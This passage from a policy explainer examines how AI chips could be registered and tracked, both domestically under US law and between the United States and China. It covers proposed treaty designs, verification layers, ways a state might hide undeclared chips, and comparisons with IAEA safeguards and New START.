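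A registry of domestic chips would therefore almost certainly need its own statute. Congress could probably pass one under its power over interstate commerce. In 2005 the Supreme Court let it ban home-grown marijuana that never left California, because the drug was part of a national market, and the link is much clearer for chips that companies ship around the world. But the Constitution would still limit how a regulator enforced the statute:

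- In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court would not let the government punish a man for failing to register an illegal gun, because registering it would have meant incriminating himself. Congress responded by barring prosecutors from using the registration against the owner for earlier offences, and by opening a 30-day amnesty. Companies cannot claim this protection, but individuals holding smuggled chips could.
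- In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court struck down a rule that made hotels show guest records to police on demand, because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first. Unannounced inspections of chip owners would probably need a similar safeguard or a warrant.

Political support may be harder to get than legal authority. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, was meant to require about 32 million companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. After lawsuits and complaints from small businesses, the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 and kept the requirement only for foreign ones. A chip registry would affect far fewer owners, but it could easily be cut back in the same way.

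### Safeguards and what they cost

Designers and legislators have several ways to reduce the harm. Each also takes away something that a regulator would want for finding dispersed training.

| Safeguard | Objection it helps to answer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that reveals only a country | Exposure of customers' sites | The regulator cannot tell which chips work together |
| Records held by sellers or an independent body | Fear of a government list | Officials can still demand the records, and hackers can steal them |
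| Exemption for small holders | Registration of ordinary people | Exempt owners can pool their chips |
| Limits on who may see records, and why | Misuse of the list | A later government can change the limits |

The landmark servers already described could support a proof that reveals only the chip's country. An independent operator would time the chip's signed replies, work out whether the chip could be in a restricted country, send the regulator a signed yes or no, and then delete the times. Supporters of the Chip Security Act describe timed checks as accurate to about 50 miles, so even the operator would not learn the chip's street address. But IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central registry, and if the registry lists the owner's address, hiding it from the operator achieves very little.

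Gun tracing already works from scattered records. Federal law forbids the government from assembling dealers' ordinary sales records into a national registry. When police recover a gun, officials ask the manufacturer which distributor it went to, then follow the sales to the first retail buyer. If chip sellers kept records the same way, investigators could trace a smuggled H100 to its first buyer, but 200 small owners working together would go unnoticed because nobody would see all 200 records at once. An independent body could search the combined records and report only suspicious patterns. Its independence would have to be real, because almost nobody was reassured when two federal agencies held Clipper's keys.

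Companies can lobby over the size of an exemption. In January 2026, officials drafting terms for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China wanted sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia pushed to raise that number to tens of thousands, according to Freedom Bunker. Even a few thousand chips would let a developer reach the EU threshold within a year. The proposed treaty limit of 16 H100-equivalents would address most of the fear about private computers, but not the complaints of small companies and university departments.

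None of these safeguards addresses the objection that the technology isn't ready, and some strengthen it. A proof that reveals only which country a chip is in and a meter that hides its readings are both harder to build than a plain report, and engineers would also have to test them against owners who try to cheat.

Congress could limit access to the registry without any new technology. It could require a warrant for searches, make misuse a crime and ban the registry's use for tax or immigration enforcement. Gun law goes further by requiring the FBI to destroy the records of approved gun buyers' background checks within 24 hours, under budget provisions named after Tiahrt, the former congressman who now warns about satellites. A chip registry could not copy that rule, because inspectors need the previous year's count to tell whether chips are missing.

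## Could chip tracking work between rival states?

Congress can write rules for American owners, but it cannot make a rival government open its data centres. The United States could make tracking a condition of sale, as the Chip Security Act would, in which case the exporter would hold the records and could punish cheating only by refusing to sell more. It could also negotiate an agreement in which each side tracks the other's chips. Both sides would then disclose what they have, and each would keep its promises as long as it believed the other was doing the same.

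### Tracking as a condition of sale

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking features and asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents. According to TRT World, Nvidia denied that such features could give the United States access to secure systems. A few days later, the company published its post against backdoors and kill switches.

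The regulator published no technical evidence, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. When President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the faster H200, analysts doubted that Beijing would let companies buy it. The trade has continued despite the suspicion. IDC still ranked Nvidia ahead of Huawei in China in the first half of 2026, though its figures may include smuggled chips.

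An exporter can insist on tracking only while buyers want its chips more than they dislike being watched. Chinese production weakens that leverage because it gives buyers an alternative and because chips made in China never enter American records. Huawei can't yet meet demand at home, so the United States still has some leverage, but less each year. BIS posts export control officers in China, but it has to arrange their checks through China's Ministry of Commerce. If a landmark server located a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, American officials would need Beijing's help to recover it, and Beijing has little reason to enforce controls aimed at China.

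An agreement could offer China looser export controls in return for accepting chip tracking. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators who could reliably monitor what chips were doing would have less need to keep the chips out of rival countries. They add that governments would need extremely high confidence before relaxing export controls, and no existing chip feature comes close to providing it.

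### Three designs for mutual tracking

Scher and Thiergart list methods that the American and Chinese governments could use to check on each other. To locate chips, the governments could send inspectors to count them and install cameras, or they could use timed replies from the chips. Inspectors could start immediately. Timed replies would reveal less about each site, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could have a different machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often make up for missing technology, so an agreement would not have to wait for secure chips if both governments admitted inspectors.

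"Compute accounting" is a proposed way to show that a known data centre is not training a forbidden model. The operator logs every job, and the other side reruns a sample to check the log. The operator then shows that the logged jobs leave too few chip-hours for a forbidden run.

Accounts of chip use would have to be very precise. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. On their assumptions, a run of that size takes about 281,000 chip-hours on H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If the operator could account for 99% of them, the other 876,000 would be enough for three forbidden runs.

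*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each designed to be able to check a whole agreement by itself, so that if one failed the others would still work.

| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of each job | A rival may have designed or made the chip |
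| Network taps | Separate devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Full coverage needs redesigned network hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power and heat readings reveal undeclared work | Readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations to the other side | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Employees contradict one another | Some people lie well |
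| National intelligence | Agents and intercepted messages reveal secret projects | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The layers would have to show whether the declared jobs happened as described, whether they followed the rules, whether declared data centres did any other work, and whether the state has undeclared chips. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of these the other side was worst at checking, so Baker and colleagues consider a system about as reliable as its weakest part. For dispersed training, the weakest part is probably the search for undeclared chips.

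Scher and colleagues' treaty is the most detailed of the three designs. The United States and China would lead a coalition with its own technical agency. Each member government would send the agency a register of every cluster above the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list each cluster's location, network links, and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. Before moving AI chips, they would also give 14 days' notice and wait for the agency's approval.

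The agency would pass all its information to the American and Chinese governments, so each would hold a full list of the other's declared AI data centres. An attacker could use that list to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

The treaty would also restrict research into distributed training methods that could work outside monitored sites. This would address the cause of the problem as well as its effects, and could slow further improvements. But developers have already published the methods behind models such as Covenant-72B, so those methods would still be known.

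### Trusting a device built by the other side

The United States would worry that a Chinese-made monitoring device was built to miss violations, and China would worry that an American one was built to spy. Both would have the same worries about features inside the chips, and chips are much harder to examine than a simple sensor.

Existing chips would not give rival states much reassurance. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the technologies that it and AMD use to protect data during processing and to check a chip's software. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the features a treaty would need most, such as meters on the chip, are among the least developed.

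Baker and colleagues therefore see advantages in separate devices that attach to existing machines. Their suggestions add up to a procedure that would let each side check for the fault it fears:

1. Both governments agree on one design, keep it as simple as possible and publish it.
2. Each sends people to watch the devices being made and assembled.
3. The host country scans the finished devices and takes some apart, to make sure that nobody has added a hidden transmitter.
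4. The host keeps the devices off the internet and limits how much data they can send out.
5. The inspecting country puts the devices in enclosures that show signs of tampering, and regularly checks a random sample.

One proposal for work that needs more computing power, such as rerunning part of a training job, is a small cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting country would supply and operate the chips, so it could trust the result. The host would control the outer room, block radio signals and search everyone who left, so that only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" got out.

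Precise readings might need a device on every chip, and making and installing millions of them would be slow. One device per server rack would be far cheaper but would make it easier to hide work. Dispersed hardware makes the problem worse, because a jointly guarded room is practical at a few large campuses but not in an office with 20 chips.

### Chips that a state does not declare

A state that owns five million H100s could declare 4.9 million and hide the rest. Every declared chip could be in the right place and pass every check. The hidden 100,000 would be only 2% of the total, but running at 30% of their peak speed for a year, they could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice as much as xAI used to train Grok 4.

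Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to find every covered cluster and move it into a declared facility, but in their appendix they allow two years to find the smallest. They expect officials to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. A cluster of 5,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run in a little over two days, so it could finish four before day 10. The plan therefore depends on governments having found most large clusters before the treaty begins. For the chips they missed, inspectors would need evidence from outside the declared sites.

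Factory output indicates how many chips should exist, but a dishonest factory could understate it. A standard wafer has room for roughly 60 chips the size of an H100, and some are always faulty. A factory that processed 10,000 wafers and reported that half the chips worked would declare 300,000 working chips. If 60% had actually worked, it could hide the other 60,000.

Inspectors could prevent this by counting chips after testing and comparing the count with supplies of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. An H100 uses five stacks of it, so 60,000 hidden chips would need 300,000 stacks. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring memory production, chip fabrication, packaging and server assembly, and stopping production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, would need a special arrangement. It already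 accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

**Procurement records** are most useful for chips bought before the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government programmes got most of their chips through traceable channels. Inspectors could check a sample of sales by chipmakers and server companies against the register. This check works well when the seller is foreign and has no reason to lie. If a state-owned company bought chips from a domestic factory, the same government could alter both the buyer's and the seller's records.

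Power use and satellite images can reveal large sites. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter, since a smelter's power lines could also supply a hidden data centre. They rate both methods very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but neither as useful for clusters of 100. A hundred H100s and their cooling draw about 140 kilowatts, which would be easy to miss in a large office building or factory.

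**Informants** can help at any scale, and Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes very useful even for clusters of 16. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each member of a team that size independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. For a team of 30, the chance would be 26%. Secret projects could therefore become easier to hide if AI systems do more of the engineering and teams shrink. The calculation also assumes that employees act independently, which they will not do if they expect prison for talking. The treaty would offer informants and their families asylum, and Baker and colleagues would have inspectors meet employees regularly in person, so that a government could not easily silence them.

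**Short-notice inspections** would follow up the leads. Under the treaty, a state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and inspectors could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 inspections a year, which could be enough to check a few suspected data centres but not hundreds of offices with a few servers each.

A more serious flaw in the draft is that either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. An inspection needs the agreement of every member of the treaty's executive council, which at first would consist only of those two countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, but a government might also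 refuse because the building housed an intelligence agency.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear inspectors have faced a state that declared some of its activities and hid others. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and found nothing seriously wrong. After the war, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it at the complex they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency approved the Additional Protocol, a stronger type of agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material and activities. The agency still relies heavily on tips, and Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

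The New START treaty between the United States and Russia shows that rivals can also inspect each other directly. It took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries regularly exchanged lists of their weapons, and every missile had a unique identifier. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after arriving in the country. At some bases they chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design.

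Those methods resemble a chip registry with random checks, and they worked for nearly a decade. But they lasted only as long as both governments cooperated. The pandemic halted visits in March 2020, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, which expired in 2026.

| | IAEA safeguards | New START | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Uranium and plutonium | Deployed missiles, bombers and warheads | AI accelerators |
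| Scale | More than 700 declared facilities | Up to 700 missiles and bombers on each side | More than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide |
| Usual owners | Power companies and laboratories, under close regulation | Armed forces | Cloud companies, businesses and universities |
| What exposes hidden items | Radiation and traces left by processing | Silos, submarines and bases that satellites can see | Heat and power use, but only while running |

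A missile needs a silo, a submarine or a large launch vehicle, and the United States and Russia had spent decades learning where to look. New START did not limit warheads in storage, partly because they are hard to count. A chip is more like a stored warhead than a missile, since it can sit unnoticed in any warehouse. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium. Processing uranium leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cotton swab years later, while a switched-off chip gives off nothing.

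Civilian use makes deliberate cheating harder to identify. Almost nobody has an innocent reason to own highly enriched uranium, so finding it in the wrong place is alarming in itself. Finding 100 undeclared H100s in a hospital might only mean that an administrator forgot to file a form. Inspectors would also see trade secrets unrelated to the treaty, and companies would have to trust a foreign government's staff to keep those secrets.

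AI chips fall behind within a few years, whereas plutonium remains usable for decades. This helps inspectors, because a state that wanted its secret stock to keep up would have to buy or build new chips regularly, and each delivery would be another chance to catch it. However, better training methods would keep some of the old chips useful.

### Deterrent or burden on the honest?

Supporters of a partial system argue that a cheating state would have to evade every source of evidence at once. If factory records, power data, informants and foreign intelligence each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 76%. A government might decide that the project was not worth risking sanctions or the collapse of the agreement. Even a failed search could help, because splitting up chips to avoid detection would make training less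 efficient.

Sceptics can answer that the sources are not independent. A government that controls the factory, the electricity company and the police can falsify the first two sources and frighten the third into silence. The honest country would then give up its lead while the other kept a hidden reserve of chips. Free newspapers and courts might also make secrets harder to keep in the United States than in China. Mutual suspicion could end the agreement even if neither side cheated. Scher and colleagues reject a system based on voluntary declarations because they expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips.

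Which side is right depends on the rule. A partial system looks worthwhile if an agreement limits only the very largest training runs. A state would then gain little by hiding 1,000 H100s, since in a year they could do only about a fiftieth of the computing behind Grok 4. A violation on a useful scale would need tens of thousands of chips, which the other side would have a reasonable chance of finding. A partial system looks inadequate under a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, because the same 1,000 chips could break the rule in less than 12 days. Baker and colleagues also doubt that any agreement could prevent a fixed amount of computing forever, because chips and training methods keep improving. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced models while countries prepare defences against them.

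### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions chips, inspections or verification.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, before a summit in Shenzhen. He expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments can exchange test methods without proving what hardware they have.

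Scher and colleagues outline stages leading from this kind of contact to a treaty. The first consists of joint statements and limited declarations about hardware. The second adds secure communication channels and confidential yearly reports on data centres' locations and capacity. Only then would the two countries test ways to verify how chips are used. The incident channel fits the second stage, but the dialogue's announced aims do not include the hardware declarations from the first. The two governments could start by declaring their largest data centres, which the other side can probably already see from space. This would reveal very little, and each could compare the other's declarations with what it already knew.
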